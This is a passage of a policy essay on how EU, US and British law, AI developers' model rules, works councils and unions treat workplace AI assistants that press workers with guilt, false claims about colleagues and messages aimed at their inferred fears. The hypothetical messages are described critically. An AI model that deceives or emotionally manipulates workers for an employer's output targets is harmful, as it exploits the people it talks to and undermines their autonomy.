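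Parliament's employment committee voted by 41 to 12, with four abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law setting minimum requirements on psychosocial risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers push for worker protections against stress, burnout and harassment* (2026). Parliament's resolution of December 2025 also calls for a health and safety assessment whenever an employer introduces or significantly changes AI tools or algorithmic management. Such an assessment could catch a guilt message before anyone receives it, if the assessor looks at the messages as well as the workload.

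### The four messages under EU law

The table shows how these rules apply to the claims handler and to a food courier who gets similar messages about deliveries. The courier is assumed to work in a country that has put the Platform Work Directive into law and to get the messages from the platform's monitoring system.

| Message | Office employee | Platform courier |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** A true count of the day's work | Lawful if she knows about the monitoring. High-risk duties will apply if the employer uses the count to evaluate her. | Lawful if the platform has explained its monitoring. |
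| **B:** "I'm proud of you and I'd hate for us to miss the target" | Lawful in itself. Repeated use may breach health and safety duties. | Lawful in itself. If she counts as an employee, repeated use may be undue pressure. |
| **C:** A false claim that colleagues will have to cover for her | Deceptive, but illegal under the AI Act only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. | The same, and probably undue pressure if she counts as an employee. |
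| **D:** B, sent only when software infers that she fears losing her work | Illegal if the software uses her voice, face or typing rhythm. If it uses her words or work log, the AI Act's emotion ban doesn't apply, but secret use probably breaches the GDPR. | Illegal whatever data the software uses to infer her fear. |

The difference in the last row is hard to justify. Parliament and the governments wrote stricter rules for platforms because platforms were the first to manage people by algorithm on a large scale, not because couriers' feelings are more private. An insurer that manages its staff through an app-like assistant has much the same power over them as a platform has over its couriers.

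The table also shows how little EU law regulates the content of a message. C is the only one of the four that is plainly false, but it is easier to defend under the AI Act than a version of D that listens to her voice, because the insurer can argue that C did no significant harm. A national labour court might well be stricter with an employer who lies to staff, and the AI Act allows member states and collective agreements to protect workers better than it does.

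### Plans for a wider ban

Parliament has asked for a law that extends the couriers' rule to everyone. Its resolution of 17 December 2025 passed by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The law would prohibit employers from collecting, storing or otherwise processing data on the "emotional, psychological or neurological states" of workers and job applicants, with no exception for text. D would then be illegal in the claims handler's case too, even if the software relied only on what she typed.

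The recommendation is very broad. The same clause would prohibit all processing of workers' biometric data, which taken literally includes a fingerprint lock on a laboratory door. It also makes no exception for an anonymous stress survey whose answers could be traced back to a small team, although employers may need such surveys to meet their health and safety duties. A final law would need some exceptions, and suppliers would try to fit their products to them. The ban would also not cover B or C, which don't use emotional data. The resolution's proposals on human oversight and on consulting workers before a system changes matter more for those two.

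Parliament's resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which alone can propose such a law. The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act, and *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists algorithmic management and AI at work among its priorities. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) describes the aim as making automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and protecting workers from excessive monitoring. The consultation ran until 28 September, and in August the Commission still hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. The package may also cover the right to disconnect, which would help the Stockholm barista who gets messages from Mona at night.

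Aloisi and De Stefano write that at the end of November Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped it would adopt the proposal in early December. There was no public sign of adoption by 5 December, so it is still unclear whether the Act will include anything about emotional data. "Excessive monitoring" could include reading workers' moods, but it could equally mean only cameras and keystroke counters.

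The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has asked for legislation on algorithmic management and AI at work. industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions, reports that ETUC wants a dedicated directive that would let workers challenge and overturn automated decisions and let their representatives see the relevant data. In Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, fears that the political climate will weaken the reforms.

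Employers' organisations such as BusinessEurope have generally argued that existing EU law already covers algorithmic management and that new rules would mostly add costs. They have a point about duplication, since an insurer that introduces an AI coach may already need data protection and safety assessments, and will face the high-risk duties as well once these apply. Parliament's resolution also asks the Commission to avoid overlapping rules and notes that 64 per cent of small and medium-sized firms see regulation or paperwork as their biggest problem. But the unions have the better argument on emotional data. A platform courier can already point to a ban, while an office worker has to argue with her employer over whether its interests outweigh hers. Copying a single clause from the Platform Work Directive would give office workers the same ban without requiring another assessment.

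A new directive wouldn't help the claims handler soon, even if the Commission proposed it quickly. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, Parliament and the governments adopted it in October 2024, and national laws were due in December 2026. At the same pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would have to be in national law by December 2031. It could take longer, since most governments have just missed such a deadline.

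## What do United States and British labour law forbid?

A California ban on reading workers' emotions takes effect on 1 January 2027, and unlike the EU's ban, it covers what workers type. But neither the United States nor Britain has a law specifically against emotional appeals at work, so a worker with any other complaint would have to bring it under laws on unions, wages, contracts or data. Under most of these laws, she would get money only if a message had caused her a legally recognised loss.

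### "I'd be hurt if you voted for a union"

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to organise, bargain collectively and act together over their working conditions. It excludes supervisors, farm workers and independent contractors. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who use these rights. Section 8(c), which Congress added in 1947, protects an employer's statements of opinion as long as they contain no threat of reprisal or force and no promise of benefit.

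Suppose the claims handler's colleagues are organising, and her assistant writes, "I'd be hurt if you voted for a union." This is probably lawful, because a human owner may tell staff that a union would sadden him, and section 8(c) doesn't require such statements to be sincere. In *Midland National Life Insurance* (1982), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, decided to stop setting aside union elections merely because of misleading campaign statements.

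The answer may change if the sender has power over her. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court held that employees depend on their employer for a living and so tend to notice implied threats that a more disinterested listener would dismiss. If an agent says it would be hurt, that is closer to a threat when the agent approves shift swaps than when it only sorts files. If the agent that approves swaps adds that it "might not be able to stay so flexible about shifts", that is almost certainly a threat. An offer of better hours once the campaign is over would be an unlawful promise.

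The Board considers how a reasonable employee would understand the words, regardless of what the speaker meant, so the insurer couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had told the model to write them. There seems to be no ruling yet on an AI agent's words. But employers are already responsible for what their supervisors say, and it would be odd to excuse them for what is said by software they installed.

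Message D would be riskier for the insurer if the software read workers' chats to find out who was undecided and sent the "hurt" message only to them. The insurer would then be spying on union activity, which the Board has long treated as unlawful. The remedies are weak, though. The Board can order an employer to stop, post a notice or repay lost wages, and it can order a new election, but it can't impose a fine.

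### Compulsory meetings and a withdrawn memo

Employers often fight unions by holding mandatory staff meetings. In November 2024 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled in a case against Amazon that employers break the law if they require attendance under threat of discipline or discharge, as the NLRB's *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful* explains. The ruling overturned a 1948 precedent. Redmond, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, stresses that employers had relied on it for more than 75 years. Voluntary meetings remain lawful, according to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Restrains Employer Speech, Finds Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful* (2024).

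By the same reasoning, an employer probably can't make staff sit through a one-to-one session with an AI agent that argues against a union. That reasoning doesn't apply to a message the claims handler can close without consequences, even if the message is more personal than a speech in a canteen.

The ruling may not last. Mondaq reports that the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, has argued that it was wrongly decided, and in Jackson Lewis' *Petition for Rulemaking* (2026), employers' associations asked the Board to revisit it. On 23 September 2026 the Board's enlarged Republican majority overturned its first precedent, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, but that case concerned discipline for outbursts. Six days later, Gruenberg's *NLRB plans mass trashing of pro-worker rules* (2026) still listed the limits on compulsory meetings among Carey's targets.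 The limits therefore still apply, though perhaps not for much longer.

California tried to go further with SB 399, which protected workers who declined to attend their employer's political or religious meetings or to receive such communications. The word "communications" would have fit messages from an AI agent well. In October 2026, however, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the law because it restricts speech according to its content (Bruenig, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law*). The decision doesn't bind courts in Illinois and New York, which have similar laws, but employers there will cite it.

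Federal policy on monitoring has also reversed. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel, issued a memo on electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. She urged the Board to presume a violation wherever an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from using her rights. Under her proposal, even an employer with a good business reason would normally have had to tell staff which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the data. The Board never adopted this test, and Abruzzo's acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. Spying on union activity is still illegal, but no federal labour rule requires the insurer to explain its software.

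### State laws and bills

The United States has some rules on employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management, as the table shows, but few of them concern emotions. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center exaggerates slightly when she says in Merchant (2026), *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there are "literally no rules of the road".

| Place | Law | Status in December 2026 | Effect on emotional appeals |
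|---|---|---|---|
| California | AB 1883, on inferring emotions | Signed, starts 1 January 2027 | Bans message D |
| California | SB 947, on automated discipline and dismissal | Signed, starts 1 July 2027 | Matters only if the software helps to break another employment law |
| California | SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947 | Vetoed October 2025 | None |
| Illinois | Human Rights Act amendment on AI | In force since January 2026 | Covers only discrimination |
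| Illinois | Biometric Information Privacy Act | In force since 2008 | Requires written consent for voiceprints and face scans |
| New York State | Notice of electronic monitoring | In force since 2022 | Tells new staff that monitoring happens, not how software uses the results |
| New York City | Local Law 144, on bias audits | Enforced since 2023 | None, as it covers only hiring and promotion tools |

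Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions in 2024, then postponed its start to June 2026 to give lawmakers time to revise it. Even the original version dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, so it would have done little about a guilt-inducing message sent to every worker. Bills to restrict monitoring and automated decisions more widely, including the BOSS Act, have circulated in New York State since 2023.

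California's AB 1883 is the most important of these laws for covert emotional steering. It forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) defines such a tool as any system that collects employees' data, activities, communications or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. Message D is therefore illegal whether the assistant infers the claims handler's fear from her voice or from her typed question about renewals. The law protects employees, so it probably doesn't cover drivers and couriers who work as independent contractors. In the EU, by contrast, the ban is stronger for couriers than for office staff.

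Enforcement is the law's main weakness. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that earlier versions let employees sue, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that amendments in a Senate committee removed this right. Enforcement now rests mainly with the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, though one clause still refers to an employee recovering a penalty, and lawyers may argue about what it means. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the text doesn't define a single violation. Sending D on 220 evenings could therefore cost the insurer up to $110,000 if each message counts as a violation, or up to $500 if violations are counted per employee.

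The scope also has gaps. An early draft would have banned inferring who took part in protected activity, such as organising a union, but the final text doesn't. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that allowed safety tools only if their AI made no inferences about emotions. The enacted safety clause is less clear, and a supplier could try to sell a fear detector as a safety product.

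It is also uncertain whether the law covers software that rates how a worker sounds. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, said her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. She welcomed the new laws, but Kaiser could argue that the score describes her performance, not her feelings. California has no equivalent of the European Commission's guidelines, which count attitudes as emotions.

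The "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, would have regulated automated decisions about workers much more broadly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would burden even firms using harmless tools. He signed its successor, SB 947, along with AB 1883. Under SB 947, employers can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone from July 2027. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the result with other information or the underlying data, and the employee must get written notice, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Andon Labs would probably have complied with the ban on sole reliance, because its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a clerk. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

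SB 947 forbids using an automated system to prevent compliance with, or violate, any labour or safety law, but it has no specific provision on persuasion. To apply it to guilt messages, a regulator would first have to show that the software choosing them is an "automated decision system". The definition covers scores, classifications and recommendations that assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. A rule that picks which worker to pressure arguably fits this definition, but a chatbot that improvises guilt messages fits less well.

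### Discrimination, wages and deception

Discrimination law could cover emotional pressure that falls unequally on workers, but not pressure that makes everyone equally miserable. If the loop learned that appeals to guilt work best on women and sent them more of these appeals, the women could argue that the insurer had given them worse working conditions because of their sex. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), which concerned a police officer's transfer, the Supreme Court held that such harm needn't be significant. Pillion's hoarse voice might support a disability claim, if the condition behind it counts as a disability.

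Wage law protects workers against unpaid extra time better than it protects them against being made to feel guilty. Under the federal Fair Labor Standards Act, an employer must pay hourly staff for work it knows or has reason to know about, even if it didn't ask for the work. If message C keeps the claims handler at her desk after her shift, the assistant's log shows that she was working. She doesn't have to prove that the message was false, or even that it affected her.

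Consumer law has occasionally helped people who work through apps. In 2017 Uber paid $20 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had recruited drivers with exaggerated earnings claims. A false report of high demand, sent to keep drivers on the road, might be deceptive in the same way. It is less certain that the FTC could treat an ordinary employee as a consumer of her employer's software. Under the FTC's policy on unfair practices, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

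### Trust and confidence in Britain

British courts read a duty of mutual trust and confidence into every employment contract. The House of Lords decided the leading case, *Malik v BCCI*, in 1997. Two former employees of a bank that had been run dishonestly said its reputation had kept them from finding new jobs. The judges held that an employer must not, without reasonable and proper cause, act in a way likely to destroy or seriously damage the trust between it and its staff. They also held that employees could claim for financial losses caused by a breach.

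The duty can cover covert steering even if the insurer meant no harm, because courts judge the employer's conduct objectively. A breach can also occur before the employee finds out about it, as it did at the bank, so a year of message D could breach the claims handler's contract even if she learned of the rule only after leaving. Message C may well breach the duty too. In *Rawlinson v Brightside* (2018), an appeal tribunal held that an employer had breached it by misleading an employee about why it was dismissing him. A single insincere "I'm proud of you" almost certainly wouldn't be serious enough to breach it.

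An employee who proves the breach may still recover little money. Damages under *Malik* cover financial loss, and test cases by former bank employees failed at trial because the employees couldn't show that the stigma had kept them from getting work.

The other option is constructive dismissal, in which an employee resigns because of a serious breach and the law treats her as dismissed. She must not wait so long that she seems to have accepted the breach. An ordinary unfair dismissal claim also requires two years' service, due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027 under the Employment Rights Act 2025, and compensation doesn't cover hurt feelings. For someone with 11 days left on a temporary contract, such a claim would usually not be worth giving up a possible renewal.

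Data protection law gives British workers more protection. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and under it people can get compensation for distress even if they lost no money. In October 2023 the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers. Under the guidance, employers should tell staff what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive method, and assess the risks before starting monitoring that is likely to be high-risk. Secret monitoring is justified only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime. The guidance isn't itself law, but an insurer that secretly inferred when workers were afraid in order to time its compliments would find it hard to justify that under the legal duties behind the guidance.

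Unions want more specific rules. The Trades Union Congress published a draft bill in April 2024 that would ban emotion recognition where it harms workers and give them a right to human review of important decisions. It is a campaign document, not a government bill. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election that employers would have to consult unions before introducing surveillance technology, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 didn't include this requirement.

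### The skipped breaks

Suppose the assistant sends a version of message C in the middle of each shift: "Your team will have to cover for you if you take your break." Nobody has to cover, but the claims handler feels guilty and works through a paid break on 220 days. In the United States, the break lasts 10 minutes and she earns $25 an hour. In Britain, it lasts 20 minutes and she earns £15 an hour. Break and overtime laws protect her, though they often don't protect better-paid claims staff in the United States.

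Federal wage law doesn't require breaks, and the insurer paid her for those ten minutes, so she has no unpaid wages to claim. A fraud claim would probably fail too. The message was false and she relied on it, but she lost rest, which has no obvious monetary value.

In California, an employer that fails to provide a rest break owes the worker an extra hour's pay for that day, which comes to $5,500 over 220 days. The insurer would object that its policy allowed breaks and that she chose to skip them. But in *Brinker v. Superior Court* (2012), the state's Supreme Court said that employers may not undermine a formal policy by "encouraging the skipping of legally protected breaks". That description fits this message well. Message B, sent just before each break, might also count as encouragement, since encouragement doesn't have to be false.

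| Claim | What she could get | What she would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| US federal wage law | Nothing | No proof would help, because the insurer paid her for the time |
| California break law | $5,500 | The messages discouraged her from taking breaks |
| Colorado break law | About $917, or ten minutes' pay a day | The insurer didn't in practice permit the breaks |
| British Working Time Regulations | A sum the tribunal considers fair, with nothing for hurt feelings | The pressure amounted to refusing her the breaks |
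| British contract claim while still employed | Probably a token sum | A serious breach, plus a financial loss for anything more |
| British constructive dismissal | Lost earnings after she leaves | A serious breach, and that she resigned because of it |
| British data protection law | Compensation for distress | The insurer misused her personal data and this upset her |

The Working Time Regulations entitle British workers to a 20-minute break if they work more than six hours a day. An employer can breach them without refusing a request for a break, if its arrangements leave no real chance to rest. Awards can be small. In *Grange v Abellio London* (2018), a worker with a bowel condition received £750 for the discomfort of missing his breaks. In the same year, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Santos Gomes v Higher Level Care* that compensation for missed breaks can't include injury to feelings.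 So the law that deals most directly with breaks gives her no compensation for the guilt, which did the damage in this case.

The data protection claim is weak if the software sent the message to everyone at noon, because it hardly used her personal data. The claim is much stronger if the software chose her because it had learned from her records that she is the one who gives in.

For the break claims, she would need to show that she received the messages, that they were false, and that they changed what she did. Saved copies or screenshots would prove that she received them, and the team's rota would prove that they were false. Proving that they changed what she did is harder, because busy people skip breaks for many reasons. The best evidence would be a change in her own habits. If she took her break on 19 days out of 20 before the messages began and on 2 out of 20 afterwards, the insurer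 would have trouble finding another explanation. California employers don't have to record rest breaks, but the assistant logs every file she opens, and those logs may show that she missed her breaks.

A British worker can get some of this without suing by asking for a copy of her personal data, which is usually free and arrives within a month. California's privacy law gives staff of larger companies a similar right. In most other US states, a worker would have to sue first.

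Few workers will go to that trouble for ten minutes a day. At her wage, the extra work is worth about $917 to the insurer, a sixth of what it would owe her in California. If fewer than one in six affected workers claims, the insurer still profits from the messages. A class action could change that, but many American employers have staff sign arbitration agreements that rule one out.

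## Which rules could employers, unions and AI developers adopt?

Rules that stop the messages would help the claims handler more than compensation she would probably never claim. The model's developer could adopt such rules first, because its model writes all of the assistant's messages.

### When the employer is the operator

AI developers distinguish between operators and users. The operator is the business that deploys a model and instructs it, usually in hidden text that the model reads before each conversation. The user is the person who talks to the model. When a shop runs a chatbot, the user is a customer, but at the insurer the user is the claims handler, and the operator is her employer or a supplier working for it.

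OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions from the operator (which it calls the "developer") above the user's. This usually makes sense. A maths tutor that gives hints shouldn't hand over the solution because a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions. OpenAI gives operators wide latitude partly because it expects businesses that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That argument is much weaker at work, since the claims handler can't switch to a rival assistant without changing jobs. OpenAI also points out that people can always use its consumer products instead. At home, she could ask ChatGPT whether the false claim in message C, that her team will have to cover for her, sounds plausible. But ChatGPT wouldn't have the rota, and it couldn't stop the assistant at work from sending her another message.

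The Model Spec contains some rules that no operator can change, and many defaults that operators can.

| Behaviour | OpenAI's rule | Can the employer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating emotional closeness unprompted | Forbidden | No |
| Lying or withholding important facts | Forbidden by default | Yes, by explicit instruction |
| Pretending to have feelings | Wrong by default | Yes, by explicit instruction |
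| Making personal remarks nobody asked for | Avoid | Yes, and context alone can be enough |
| Revealing the employer's confidential instructions | Forbidden | The employer decides what is confidential |

Under these rules, a target of 45 claims a day shouldn't lead the model to write message C, because a target isn't an explicit instruction to lie. If the insurer did give that instruction, the honesty default would no longer prevent the message. OpenAI warns that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies, but it could enforce them only if it found out. Whether the rules allow message B ("I'm proud of you and I'd hate for us to miss the target") depends on whether the insurer has told the model to play a proud teammate. The ban on escalating closeness might stop something more intimate, such as "You're so special to me", but B is probably too mild for the ban to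 apply.

OpenAI's default rule against misleading people also bars a model from denying that it is an AI. But an operator may have a bot conceal which model it runs on, as in the Model Spec's example of a bot called Fred.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps a departure from the default "transparent and legible". At work, the instruction is legible mainly to the employer who wrote it. In a Model Spec example, a shop tells its assistant to use "empathetic language" when refusing refunds, and the assistant is supposed to keep this instruction secret. If the claims handler asked whether her assistant had been told to encourage her when her output drops, it could also politely refuse to tell her.

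The Model Spec also forbids a model to steer people towards its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by selective emphasis. Closing more claims is the insurer's agenda, however, so OpenAI's broader promise fits better. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, whoever deploys them. Whether that covers B depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

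Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar arrangement. The Decoder reports that its constitution for Claude distinguishes between Anthropic, operators and users, and requires Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults". Anthropic lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn it against the people it talks to. An operator can't have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their own interests. These limits protect workers better than defaults that an employer can override. But "their own interests" is open to dispute, since the insurer will reply that meeting the target helps the claims handler keep her job. Lawfare criticises the constitution for giving little detail on its implications for operators and users, and more detail on employment would help.

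OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from inferring people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. The ban on inferring emotions isn't limited to faces and voices, so it seems to cover inferences from text, which the EU's ban leaves out. But it is a term in a contract between OpenAI and its customer, so an employee of that customer can't enforce it. She may not know whose model her assistant uses.

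### What a developer's rules can't reach

OpenAI stresses that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product. This matters most for message D, which is B sent only to people who seem afraid of losing their contracts. A supplier could ask a model for twenty encouraging messages to an office team, store them, and have a separate program choose who gets which. The model would have written harmless messages, with no sign that the program would use them on frightened people. OpenAI acknowledges that a model often can't tell whether anyone other than the operator will read its output.

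A supplier can also avoid a developer's supervision altogether by running a model on its own computers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2025 the company released two models for others to run on their own computers.

Developers could still do more for workers with little extra effort. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles that give teenagers extra protection, and it could do the same for people who use a model because their employer requires it. The model would then refuse to make false statements about a worker's job, or to claim feelings in order to get more work from her, even if the employer instructed it to. If she asked whether it had instructions about her effort, it would have to tell her. The model often couldn't tell whether it was talking to an employee, but OpenAI could require operators to declare this when they sign up, and an operator that lied would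 be breaking its contract. Workers don't seem to have these protections yet, since the later changes in OpenAI's release notes, up to August 2026, mainly concern teenagers, unsupported premises and being clear about a model's capabilities.

### Telling workers what the software is for

An employer controls the whole system, including the program that chooses the messages, so it can adopt rules that a developer can't. The easiest rule is to tell workers that a message comes from an AI and what the AI is for. A notice could read, "This assistant is an AI. It chooses messages that have led people to close more claims."

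Employers will want to leave out the second sentence. They could replace it with "to support you in your role", which is true of almost any software, or put it on page 30 of a staff handbook. They could also avoid disclosure by having a team leader forward the messages under her own name. Honest disclosure may reduce output, since employees in the field experiment by Tong and colleagues became less productive once they knew that their feedback came from an AI.

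Even a clear notice may not protect workers. Emotional appeals can affect people who know that they come from software, and workers soon stop paying attention to a notice they see every day. Knowing that the source is an AI can even help the employer, as the Minecraft experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests, since participants reacted calmly to low ratings. And if the claims handler needs the job, the notice doesn't give her a way to do anything about the messages.

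Disclosure is more useful as a test for the employer, which shouldn't use a selection rule it is unwilling to disclose. A complete notice for message D would say, "You are getting this because you seem afraid of losing your contract." No insurer would send that.

### False claims and frightened workers

A ban on false claims about colleagues and consequences would rule out message C. The assistant could mention colleagues, contracts or penalties only when it could look the fact up, and it would link to the record. To write C, it would have to check the rota, which would show that nobody has to cover. The supplier would have to connect the assistant to more of the insurer's systems, and the check would fail whenever the rota was out of date. Predictions are also hard to check, because "we may miss the target" is rarely false when someone says it.

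An employer could get round the ban with a vague message such as "the team is stretched tonight". It could also make C true. If the insurer changed the rota so that colleagues took over every unfinished file, the assistant could truthfully tell her so each evening, and she would feel just as guilty. The ban therefore needs to be combined with some control over how the employer arranges the work.

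Message D shows why a rule is needed against choosing messages by inferred emotion. But a program could get around that rule by using a substitute. Without estimating fear, it could still learn that message B works on people whose contracts end within two weeks. It is safer to list the information the program may use, such as the type of file and its legal deadline, and exclude everything else, including contract dates and how a worker responded to earlier pressure. This would also block some helpful messages. Software that detected signs of exhaustion couldn't suggest a break to that person, though it could suggest one to everybody after two hours.

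This rule makes emotional messages less profitable, but it doesn't always stop them. Suppose three people in a team of 30 fear for their contracts, and B leads each of them to close three more claims a day. B irritates the other 27, who each close half a claim less. If the insurer sends B only to the frightened three, it gains nine claims a day. If it has to send B to everyone or no one, sending it loses 4.5 claims, so the insurer will stop. But if the irritated workers each close only a fifth of a claim less, the insurer still gains 3.6 claims by sending B to the whole team. It would then do so under the rule, and the three frightened people would be no better off.

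### Wellbeing, tone and someone to complain to

Some employers offer chatbots for stress or low mood. These should run separately from any software that scores or assigns work, and neither system should have access to the other's data. Otherwise, the assistant could use what the claims handler tells the chatbot about her sick daughter to choose its next message. But this separation also means that if half a team tells the chatbot they can't sleep, nobody who could lower the team's target will find out. Reports on whole teams would help, but they should cover only large groups, because a small group's average can reveal an individual's score. For example, if a team of four has an average stress score of 6, and the average falls to 5 when one person goes on leave, that person's score was 9.

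Separating the data also doesn't stop an employer from sending everyone who complains about targets to a sympathetic chatbot instead of changing the targets.

Workers should be able to switch off the assistant's persona, meaning its name, claimed feelings and chatty tone, and still get the information. This is technically easy, and OpenAI already lets ChatGPT users adjust the model's warmth and use of emoji. Some people would keep the persona because they like it. The main way to undermine this rule is to penalize workers informally, for example when a manager decides that people who use the plain version aren't team players. To prevent this, the setting should be hidden from managers and from the program that chooses messages. Switching off the persona doesn't change when messages arrive, however, so a plain "three claims short of the target" still targets a worker's fear if it arrives only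 on her most anxious evenings.

Every AI system should have a named person who is accountable for its messages. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, unclear accountability for wrong decisions was the most commonly reported concern about algorithmic management. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops on AI "manager clones" in which managers and workers also raised accountability and wanted clear limits on what a clone could do. One sensible limit is that a clone may not express pride or disappointment unless the manager it imitates has approved the message.

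The main burden is the time it takes to handle complaints. If 1,000 workers get one message a day and one message in 200 leads to a complaint, the named person has five complaints a day to deal with. The employer could defeat the purpose by appointing someone junior who can only apologise, so the person needs the power to stop a message the same day and to correct a worker's record. Aloisi and De Stefano go further and propose a legal duty to suspend harmful systems. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy, and suppliers to remain accountable for its flaws.

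Of these rules, the ban on false claims and the limits on what the program may use to choose messages would probably protect the claims handler most, because they change what she receives. A notice or an off switch leaves her to protect herself. But an employer that writes its own rules can drop them when output falls, which is a good reason to put them in an agreement with workers.

### Works councils

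German law gives workers unusually strong rights over this kind of software. As NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* explains, employees in any workplace with at least five of them may elect a works council, which shares decisions on working hours, leave, monitoring and dismissal procedures. Its say over monitoring covers technology that can track behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. The claims handler's assistant counts closed claims, so a German insurer would need the works council's agreement before switching it on. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Employers in Austria and the Netherlands also need a works council's approval for monitoring technology.

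This right concerns monitoring and doesn't clearly extend to a kind word from an assistant. But a works council can agree to the counting on condition that the insurer accepts rules on messages. It could go further and bargain over the number the software is set to increase. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that workers can help define the problem a system solves and choose the data and fairness criteria it uses. If the target counted only claims closed within normal hours, the software could not raise the claims handler's total by keeping her late, whatever words it had learned to use.

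A works council also needs to understand what it is agreeing to. A 2021 German law made it easier for works councils to bring in an outside expert on AI. At one German telecommunications company, agreements with the works council require management to consult it before buying new technology and to outline planned digital measures for the next two years. Early notice helps because, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed.

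These rights are limited, partly because many workplaces have never elected a works council. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court also held that a works council had no say over staff using ChatGPT through their own private accounts, since the employer couldn't see the data. An employer's good intentions don't make up for these limits. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2025) studied a firm whose managers didn't intend surveillance, and found that its system still centralised knowledge and left workers with less power.

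### Union agreements

Where workers have no works council, a union can negotiate similar rules into a contract. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios requires a studio to tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. The Teamsters' 2023 contract with the delivery company UPS bans cameras that face the driver. In December 2023 ZeniMax, a games company owned by Microsoft, agreed to notify its workers' union when AI might affect their work and to bargain over it on request.

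None of these clauses deals with emotional appeals, but each could be adapted. A clause for the claims handler might read: "The employer will not use software that selects messages to workers by their inferred feelings, contract status or past response to pressure." It could also require the insurer to notify the union of any change to the number the software maximises. It would bind the insurer only until the contract expired, and only for the staff covered. People on temporary contracts need the clause most, but unions often find them the hardest to organise.

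TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that 63 per cent of firms in the OECD's survey claimed to consult workers, but mainly managers (*New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*). It also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that the links between algorithmic management and worse working conditions vary considerably between European countries, and they take this as a sign that institutions matter. But countries with strong unions differ in many other ways, so neither finding shows that bargaining itself reduces the harm.

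### An experiment in three German firms

The most direct test of consultation is a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms, which Anna Milanez describes in the OECD paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025). The researchers altered a simulated algorithmic management system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design the system, and agreed on a design that they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains while improving the workers' jobs.

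Milanez reports an agreement about a simulation, but Aloisi and De Stefano describe this result as consultation having "preserved productivity gains", which makes it sound as if output had held up in a working factory. People who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it, and three firms in one industry are too few to show how often such talks would succeed. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants, sectors and countries.

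The experiment is evidence against the idea that any gain for workers must reduce productivity. It is only indirect evidence about emotional appeals, because it didn't test warmth or guilt. An insurer could run a version of it fairly cheaply by showing staff a month of simulated messages under several selection rules, together with the expected output, and asking which rule they would accept. If they chose one that reduced output by two claims a week, both sides would at least know how much output they would lose by leaving guilt out.

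### The case for lighter rules

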